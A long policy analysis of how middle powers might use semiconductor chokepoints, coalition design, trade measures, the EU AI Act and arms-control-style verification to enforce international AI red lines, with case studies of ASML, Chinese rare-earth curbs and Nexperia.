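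| October 2023 | United States | Above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Zero de minimis: ASML needed an American licence if the machine would make advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch licensing replaced American licensing |
| December 2024 | United States | No single threshold | Machines re-exported from third countries | The foreign direct product rule applied |

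ASML sold heavily to China while the governments tightened these rules. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. China's share of its immersion DUV sales rose from 26% to 45% over the same period, and reached 70% in 2024. The 2023 increase was possible partly because the Dutch government issued licences in September that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November.

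American officials objected when they noticed. One of them later told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". The volume of sales also surprised the Dutch government. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and in January 2024 his government revoked licences for two of the models. A government that hopes to use a company as leverage has to know what the company is selling, and the company may care more about its sales than about the government's leverage.

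### What the negotiators remembered

For the study, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials involved in the talks. Their accounts support the view that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV machines when they did.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had influence. The United States restricted its own companies first, which Alan Estevez, then a senior US official, called a "down payment" to show allies that America would bear some of the cost. It then waited nine months after the January deal before applying its own law to Dutch machines. Former officials attributed Dutch influence to a small, expert negotiating team and Rutte's personal attention, as well as to ASML.

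Dylan finds this unconvincing. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance. Washington could also have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and others said they should have moved faster. They held back mainly because Biden wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them, and partly because foreign companies might redesign their products to avoid American technology. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

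The worry about redesign also gave the Dutch a kind of leverage, but this came from what companies might do over many years, not from anything the Dutch government could threaten. Biden's regard for allies gave the Dutch some influence too, but they would have had it without ASML, and it depended on who was president.

The study relies on interviews with a small, select group of officials, and the former American negotiators among them may prefer to remember their restraint as generosity. The post is also a preview of a forthcoming paper. More importantly, the Dutch do not seem to have threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have responded if they had. A coalition on AI would also be asking for much more than the Dutch, who wanted to go on selling to China. It would want Washington to restrict American companies or the American army. However,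 EUV machines are scarcer now than they were then, so losing them would hurt American AI companies more.

The Dutch did gain time, since ASML had most of 2023 to fill Chinese orders, and their government kept formal control of its licences by adopting American thresholds. Having a chokepoint seems to have affected when the controls began and who issued the licences more than what was restricted.

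### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace it and cutting off supplies would hurt the leading power more than the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand escalation, in the chip trade or in other fields such as finance and defence, for as long as it matters.

| Country | Could the United States replace the supply? | Who would lose more? | Where could Washington escalate? |
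|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (EUV machines) | No | The Netherlands at first, because existing chip factories would keep running | The EUV light source; NATO |
| Japan (photoresist) | Not soon | Possibly the United States, because factories use photoresist constantly | AI chips; car tariffs; its promise to defend Japan |
| South Korea (high-bandwidth memory) | Partly, from Micron | Hard to say; chips are South Korea's largest export | Tariffs; American troops in South Korea |
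| Taiwan (advanced chips) | Not for years, despite TSMC's factories in Arizona | Both would suffer severely | Arms that Taiwan can hardly buy elsewhere |

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. ASML earns about 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), and its EUV machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. If the Netherlands embargoed the factories that make American chips, ASML would lose many of its best customers well before AI companies ran short of chips.

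Taiwan has the most to withhold, since a halt at TSMC would stop deliveries of most advanced AI chips almost at once. But it is also the least able to resist American pressure. China claims the island, and American law provides for selling Taiwan arms but does not commit the United States to defend it. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, which stations tens of thousands of troops in each. The Dutch rely on NATO for their defence while Russia is at war in Europe.

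Washington would probably not abandon an ally over an AI rule, because it keeps troops in Asia for its own reasons and withdrawing them would please China. But a president could alarm a government in Seoul or Taipei just by casting doubt on US protection. That government would have more to lose from testing the threat than Washington would from making it.

Together, the four could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips, so they would easily meet the first condition. They would also come much closer to meeting the second. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, projects that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure that would be of little use without chips. The third condition would remain a problem because all four depend on the United States for military protection. They could share some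 of the economic cost of retaliation, but the Netherlands, for example, cannot replace American troops in South Korea.

Brookings says Washington might respond to a coalition in milder ways, such as putting conditions on licences for AI chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, or using security ties to discourage members. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and would be an obvious target. Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use their supplies as a weapon at all, and to reduce their dependence first.

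The three conditions are strict because they describe an open confrontation, and a smaller request needs less leverage. The United States might accept outside tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons rather than risk a dispute over EUV machines, particularly if American companies already ran similar tests. It would be far less likely to give up an autonomous weapon to avoid the same dispute.

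### How China moved Washington with rare earths

China changed American policy by withholding supplies. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need such magnets for motors and other parts. Chinese officials were slow to grant licences, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to shut a Chicago factory for a week. Later that month the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but it lifted the restrictions in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms, as Rogowsky recounts.

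The events of that autumn are better evidence than that exchange alone, in which Washington gave up a restriction only weeks old. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced that many foreign products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, in effect a Chinese de minimis rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods.

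China met all three conditions. It mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%, according to *Pax Silica*, the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano's analysis of an American-led group on chip supplies. The institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade, even if other countries build their own refineries. China also lost little by withholding exports, since rare earths and magnets earn it only a few billion dollars a year. ASML, by contrast, had sales of about €28 billion in 2024 and is the most valuable company on the Dutch stock market. China does not rely on American troops for its defence, and its huge economy and nuclear weapons limit what Washington can do to it.

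It also helped that a magnet shortage takes effect quickly, stopping a car factory within weeks. Withholding lithography machines takes a year or more to have much effect, and the government doing so must endure retaliation in the meantime.

Even so, China won temporary concessions on trade and export rules, and the United States kept most of its controls on advanced chips. The shortage also gave Washington a reason to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

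Among middle powers' products, Japanese photoresist most resembles rare earths. The photoresist business is small compared with the chip industry that depends on it, factories use photoresist every day, and it spoils if they store it for long. If Japan stopped selling it, chip production could fall within months. But most of the factories that would stop first are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Japan could put pressure on Washington mainly by harming its own potential partners. Japan would also still depend on the United States for its defence.

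### Chinese retaliation over Nexperia

The Netherlands learned in 2025 how quickly a larger country can retaliate. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents and go into almost every car. Wingtech was on an American blacklist, and the ownership rule of 29 September extended the American export restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to gain the power to block the company's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court soon suspended the executive.

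On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Car manufacturers had few of the chips in stock and could not quickly approve other suppliers. Honda halted production in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. China began to allow exports again after Trump and Xi met, and the White House announced the resumption as part of their truce. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

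The Dutch government said it had acted on its own concerns, though court records showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to leave before the company could get an exemption from American restrictions. Whatever its motive, the Netherlands held out for about seven weeks, and the United States and China settled much of the dispute between themselves.

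Nexperia shows that a company can be a chokepoint without making advanced products. China could disrupt carmakers on three continents with some of the cheapest chips in the world because nobody had arranged a substitute. The case does not show what would happen if the Dutch withheld EUV machines, since they were not trying to use a chokepoint.

### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile drawn many of these countries into Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to coordinate supplies for AI, from minerals to chips, and to reduce its members' reliance on China. By June 2026 the group included Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). By September it had 24 signatories. Taiwan took part in the founding meeting only as a guest.

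The European Union hesitated before joining Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance. Bertuzzi reported in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* that France portrayed the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe. France and several other governments asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join to present a united European front to Washington. The European Commission answered that the founding declaration was not legally binding, and the EU joined on 23 June, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also signed that day. He was in Washington the same week that his government was lobbying against an American bill to restrict ASML, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting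 ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

Members can legally join a treaty on AI, but the group's leaders have a different approach to regulation. When 35 signatories endorsed a statement on AI opportunity two days later, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

A draft State Department letter went further. It said the 35 signatories could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to a Reuters report of 14 August cited by Brookings. The immediate target seems to have been a new AI organisation led by China, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter.

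On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. It calls for coordinated efforts against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions", according to the version in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It also commits the signatories to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", but never names China (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Japan could still legally withhold photoresist, but it had just promised to oppose that kind of action.

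Neither the EU nor the Netherlands was among the first ten signatories. Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet relaying a Financial Times report, said in *US, Nine Allies Sign Strategic Pact to Secure Global AI Technologies* that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to join the following week. By early December, it was unclear whether they had.

### New American controls

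Middle powers depend on American AI models as well as American chips. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. The directive applied to foreigners in general, so it was not a punishment for any one country. It also hurt American users, and issuing such orders often would hurt them repeatedly. Still, a hospital or ministry that relies on such a model could lose access on the day an order arrives.

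The MATCH Act, which the Dutch were fighting in June, could put ASML under tighter American control. Under the Senate version, Washington would first have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt its restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that if the talks failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the allies' companies. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and their servicing at certain Chinese factories. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

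The Dutch have openly opposed the bill. According to Hindustan Times, Sjoerdsma said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. This was more European support than was visible in 2023, when the Dutch worried about being the only EU country to take a stand against China.

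It had not stopped the bill by early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had cleared the measure for the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. They had softened one provision, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. Dutch objections may have contributed to that change. But Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so American companies also had good reason to lobby for it.

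The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the bill becomes law and the controls take effect, the Netherlands could still stop ASML from servicing machines in China, which is the strongest pressure it has left on China. But it would need US permission to restore the service, so it could not promise to do so in return for a concession, and China would have less reason to bargain with it.

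## How a coalition could grow and hold together under pressure

A country that defies Washington or Beijing on its own bears all the retaliation. A coalition could spread the retaliation among its members, but it has to start small. The first members risk retaliation immediately, while most of the benefits come only after many others have joined. Each government therefore has a reason to wait, and if they all wait, the coalition never forms.

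### The first joiner's problem

In an invented example, many identical countries decide one after another whether to join a ban. A country that joins when k others are already in gains a benefit of k, because a larger group has more influence over outsiders. A great power retaliates against the members. The total harm may be fixed at 30 and split equally among all k + 1 members, so that each suffers 30 ÷ (k + 1). Or the great power may be able to inflict the full 30 on every member.

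| Others already in (k) | Benefit of joining | Cost if members share the 30 | Cost if each member pays 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 31 | 31 | 0.9 | 30 |

If members share the retaliation, a country gains from joining k others when k × (k + 1) is more than 30. It breaks even with five others and gains with six or more. If each member bears the full retaliation, a country gains only with 31 or more others. The first country to join loses 30 either way.

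A coalition can also unravel. Seven members who share the retaliation each gain 6 and lose about 4.3. If two leave, the other five each gain 4 and lose 6, so they would all do better outside the coalition.

The example assumes that governments look only at who has already joined, but a real government might join early because it expects others to follow. Countries also differ, and the EU would add far more to a coalition than Iceland would. The example also leaves out what retaliation costs the great power. Tariffs on 32 countries would raise prices for its own consumers, so as the coalition grows, it becomes less plausible that the great power would impose the full penalty on every member.

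The example makes joining look too attractive because it assumes that outsiders get no benefit. In practice, a country outside an agreement on DNA screening would still be safer if its neighbours screened their orders. If outsiders still received half the benefit, joining would be worthwhile only once k reached 8 with shared retaliation, or 61 without it. On the other hand, some bans, such as one on a government's surveillance of its own people, are worth having even if nobody else joins.

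### Entry thresholds and the cost of leaving

A ratification threshold protects early joiners because they have no duties until enough states have ratified for the treaty to take effect. In the example where members share the retaliation, a threshold of seven would keep any state from being bound to a coalition too small to be worthwhile. If each member instead faced the full retaliation, the threshold would have to be 32.

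If the threshold is set at the bare minimum, losing one or two members could break up the coalition. A higher threshold gives more protection but takes longer to reach. No threshold stops a great power from threatening governments before the treaty takes effect, when threats may work best.

The threshold for a treaty to take effect can count market share as well as countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications, but those parties had to account for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise require its members to control a minimum share of DNA sales or drone production, so that thirty countries with no relevant industry could not bring it into force by themselves.

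Penalties for leaving could slow the loss of members. In the coalition that has shrunk to five, each member loses 2 by staying, so a penalty of more than 2 would keep it in. But a heavy penalty would deter hesitant governments from signing. Finland might never have joined the landmine treaty on such terms. A milder approach is to treat a country that leaves like any other outsider, so that it loses the privileges of membership but faces no further penalty.

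### Trade limits on countries outside

Trade limits on non-parties make staying out more expensive. If every member of the invented coalition imposed a cost of 1 on each outsider, joining would be better than staying out once k reached 4 with shared retaliation, or 16 without it.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to non-parties too. The restrictions later covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that showed they were complying with the treaty's limits could keep trading. Every UN member has since joined.

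In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's trade restrictions made joining the better choice for a country once enough of its trading partners had joined. Without the restrictions, a country could stay out, enjoy the repaired ozone layer and take business from manufacturers that obeyed the treaty. Barrett stresses that the threat to restrict trade was credible because members gained from carrying it out. If they had kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, and they would have lost both the business and the environmental benefit.

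The trade restrictions don't fully explain the ozone treaty's success. The United States expected to gain far more from protecting the ozone layer than it would spend, companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 richer parties agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade. Members may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and since 2000 they may not trade with non-members in a second group, which includes some chemicals with commercial uses. American manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. But it had helped to negotiate the convention and was already destroying its stockpile, so the trade limits added pressure on a government that was mostly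 willing to join. Egypt and North Korea have not joined despite the limits.

Barrett's point about credibility suggests that trade limits would suit some AI red lines much better than others. A ban on buying unscreened DNA would protect suppliers that pay for screening from cheaper competitors, so members would have a commercial reason to enforce it. European and Japanese camera companies might welcome a similar rule on surveillance equipment. A threat to ban American chatbots would be less credible today because members' own companies depend on them. An army that needs foreign drones would also be reluctant to give up its supplier.

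### What trade law would allow

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to ban imports from each other or to treat one member worse than another. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the WTO and would keep their rights under its rules even if they stayed out of an AI treaty.

The security exception lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain situations. These include trade in arms, supplies for armed forces, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that judges may check whether such a situation exists. The United States insists that each state decides for itself, so it would be awkward for Washington to complain when another state uses the exception.

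A ban on trade in autonomous weapons, or in parts meant for them, would probably qualify for the WTO's security exception. Limits on selling face-recognition cameras to a city's police would not, except in an emergency, so a coalition would have to defend them under the separate exception for public morals. WTO judges accepted in 2014 that this exception could justify the EU's ban on seal products, but found that the EU had applied the ban unfairly. The exception for protecting human life and health fits a DNA screening requirement, particularly if members accept any supplier that screens, whether or not its country has joined the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's provision for countries that kept to its limits without joining is a good model.

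AI services come under a different WTO agreement, which has a similar security exception. A country's duties under it depend on which services the country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. Enforcement is weak because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A coalition that restricted trade would therefore face a greater risk from tariffs than from a WTO ruling.

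### Two plans to stop superintelligence

Two published plans describe such coalitions in detail, though for a broader aim. The coalitions would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, because it might escape control and cause human extinction.

Under one plan, middle powers would start without either superpower, and the agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU and Japan together produce slightly over a fifth of world output at market exchange rates but have only about 7% of the world's people. Adding India would make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would need Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and several other countries.

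Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outside country pursued more dangerous research, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to full economic isolation. The treaty would set out these steps in advance so that outsiders knew what to expect and no single member attracted all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The plan also relies on rivalry between the superpowers, because either could isolate the other by joining once the coalition was large enough.

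The other plan starts with the superpowers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California propose a coalition whose executive council would at first consist of the United States and China. Their draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval above 10²². The higher limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much by their own figures. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

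Under MIRI's proposal, countries that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computers for beneficial work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, host or teach banned research anywhere. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and could still face sanctions or sabotage if it later tried to build superintelligence.

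Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A coalition with narrower aims could still use some of the agreement's mechanisms.

| Part of the plans | Use for narrow red lines |
|---|---|
| A minimum size before duties begin | Useful, but the treaty should count relevant industry as well as GDP and population |
| Responses agreed in advance | Useful for trade and government purchasing |
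| A ban on helping outsiders do what members may not | Very useful; it would stop a member's companies from building another country's mass surveillance system |
| Computing power and technical help for new members | Useful for attracting poorer countries, though middle powers have less to share than the superpowers |
| Limits on computing power | Relevant to general models that could help with biological weapons; drones and face recognition need too little |
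| Economic isolation, sabotage and self-defence | Not usable |

The harshest measures make sense only to a government that believes human survival is at stake. Few countries would stop all trade with China over mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and none would bomb a data centre over it. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is plainly not an armed attack. A clause authorising such measures in a treaty on narrow red lines would frighten away the cautious governments the treaty needs.

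The rivalry argument is also weaker for narrow bans. A superpower might join a coalition to stop its rival from building superintelligence first, but pressure on its rival to give up domestic surveillance gives it much less reason to give up its own.

### Whether Washington could pick members off

Washington could offer one member a trade deal and threaten another without confronting the whole coalition. Such pressure worked in June 2025, when President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later.

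A large coalition can still give way under pressure. In April 2025, 63 countries at the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, approved a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. Before the vote to adopt it in October, American officials threatened its supporters with trade penalties, port fees and visa restrictions. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers also opposed the plan, so American pressure was not the only cause. But the plan's supporters had no arrangement to compensate a country that the United States singled out.

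A compensation fund would help against that kind of pressure by removing much of the advantage of choosing a weak target. If Washington imposed a cost of 30 on one of 15 members and all of them shared it equally, each would pay 2. Sharing would make no difference if Washington imposed a cost of 30 on each of the 15, but Washington would then be in 15 disputes at once and would have to accept the cost at home.

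The EU comes closest to working this way. Its members have a single trade policy, and since December 2023 an "anti-coercion instrument" has let them answer economic pressure with tariffs and limits on services, investment or public contracts. Using it requires the agreement of a large majority of governments, so no single one can veto it. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. The EU had tariffs ready on €93 billion of American goods, and some governments wanted to use the instrument for the first time. Trump withdrew the threat four days after making it. Falling markets and talks with NATO's secretary general may have influenced him as much as European unity did.

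No fund can replace American military protection, and Washington can also control chip supplies country by country. On 16 November 2026 it announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule exempts US-based companies. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips through foreign data centres, but Washington could attach political conditions to similar licences.

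Forethought, a British research group, published a rival plan in which middle powers would use their leverage to get guaranteed access to the best AI, in return for helping the United States stay ahead of China. To make the bargain credible, they would be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused. The plan would appeal to governments that fear losing access more than they fear any of the three harms. But a country can't easily demand both access and a ban from the same supplier. If each government bargained for its own access, Washington could also offer each one access in return for dropping its demand for a ban.

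The objection is therefore strong when a coalition wants Washington to restrain American companies or the American army. It is much weaker for rules that members apply to their own police or DNA purchases, because Washington would gain little by punishing members for these and would do some harm to the United States.

### Access to the European market

The EU can put pressure on AI companies without a new treaty or an export ban. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before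 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It says the risks they must assess include models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the law.

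The Commission does not seem to have announced a fine or ordered a model off the market by early December, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening a case against X to imposing its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Later that month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the country. If the Commission used its AI powers against a large American developer, it could expect similar entry bans, or tariffs.

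Setting conditions on market access has some advantages over withholding chipmaking machines. It can affect a company's sales at once, and it puts pressure on the company, which can fix the problem, rather than on its government. The same rules apply to European, American and Chinese developers, which makes them easier to defend at the WTO. They may also protect people outside Europe. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that companies tend to follow European rules worldwide when making separate versions of a product is difficult or expensive. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with a virus would probably keep that training for all its customers, but it could more easily switch off a separate filter outside Europe.

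Europe's dependence on American technology weakens its threat to shut companies out of its market. Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but criticises Europe for relying on regulation while building too little technology of its own. If the Commission ordered a leading model withdrawn, European hospitals and companies that used it would suffer too. Companies can also choose to keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules.

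The EU would have a stronger position if Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil required the same tests, because a developer that refused to run them would lose many more customers. These governments and the EU could also accept each other's results, so companies wouldn't have to pay to repeat tests. But this would mainly help with biological weapons, because the AI Act exempts military and intelligence uses, and a police force in another region can use a model that Europe has rejected.

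### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. He called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It has no legal force, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

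On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI). The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they set. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January. These are useful precautions against models behaving unexpectedly, but none forbids a use of AI, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty.

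Talks with China are at an early stage. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

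Biological weapons may be the most promising subject for the US-China AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he said both sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). A coalition that required similar tests would be asking for something both governments at least discuss.

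Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

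Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, it would not ban autonomous weapons. A general could order an offensive by a thousand drones that choose their own targets, and a human would still have launched the operation. The two leaders may only have extended their countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to a wider and vaguer set of decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

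That week, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA also quoted him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two presidents leaves each in charge of his own country's companies. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in October.

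The bilateral talks could make a coalition harder to build if middle powers decide to wait for the superpowers. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, governments that wait will get little more than an incident hotline and some shared testing methods. Middle powers could meanwhile use the American accord. For example, once the six companies have hired their auditors, the European Commission could request the findings on any model sold in Europe and check them against the AI Act.

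## Detecting violations and answering them

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company because the company wants to sell in Europe. A coalition has no such leverage over a foreign army, police force or state laboratory, so it needs other ways to catch a government that breaks a treaty. Enforcement takes four steps: someone notices a possible violation, investigators prove it, they attribute it to a government, company or person, and other states penalize whoever is responsible.

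### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it relies mainly on bookkeeping. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material and compare it with what the records imply:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

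A plant that began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

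Inspectors can sometimes prove that a declaration is false without finding the missing material. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to several operations. It was easy to tell who was responsible, because only the government ran the site. But North Korea refused to let inspectors into two more sites, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

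The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) counts weapons, chemicals and the sites that make them. Its inspectors visit declared sites, test samples and compare each country's annual declarations with trade records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site that another member has not declared. No member seems ever to have done so, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the member that requested it.

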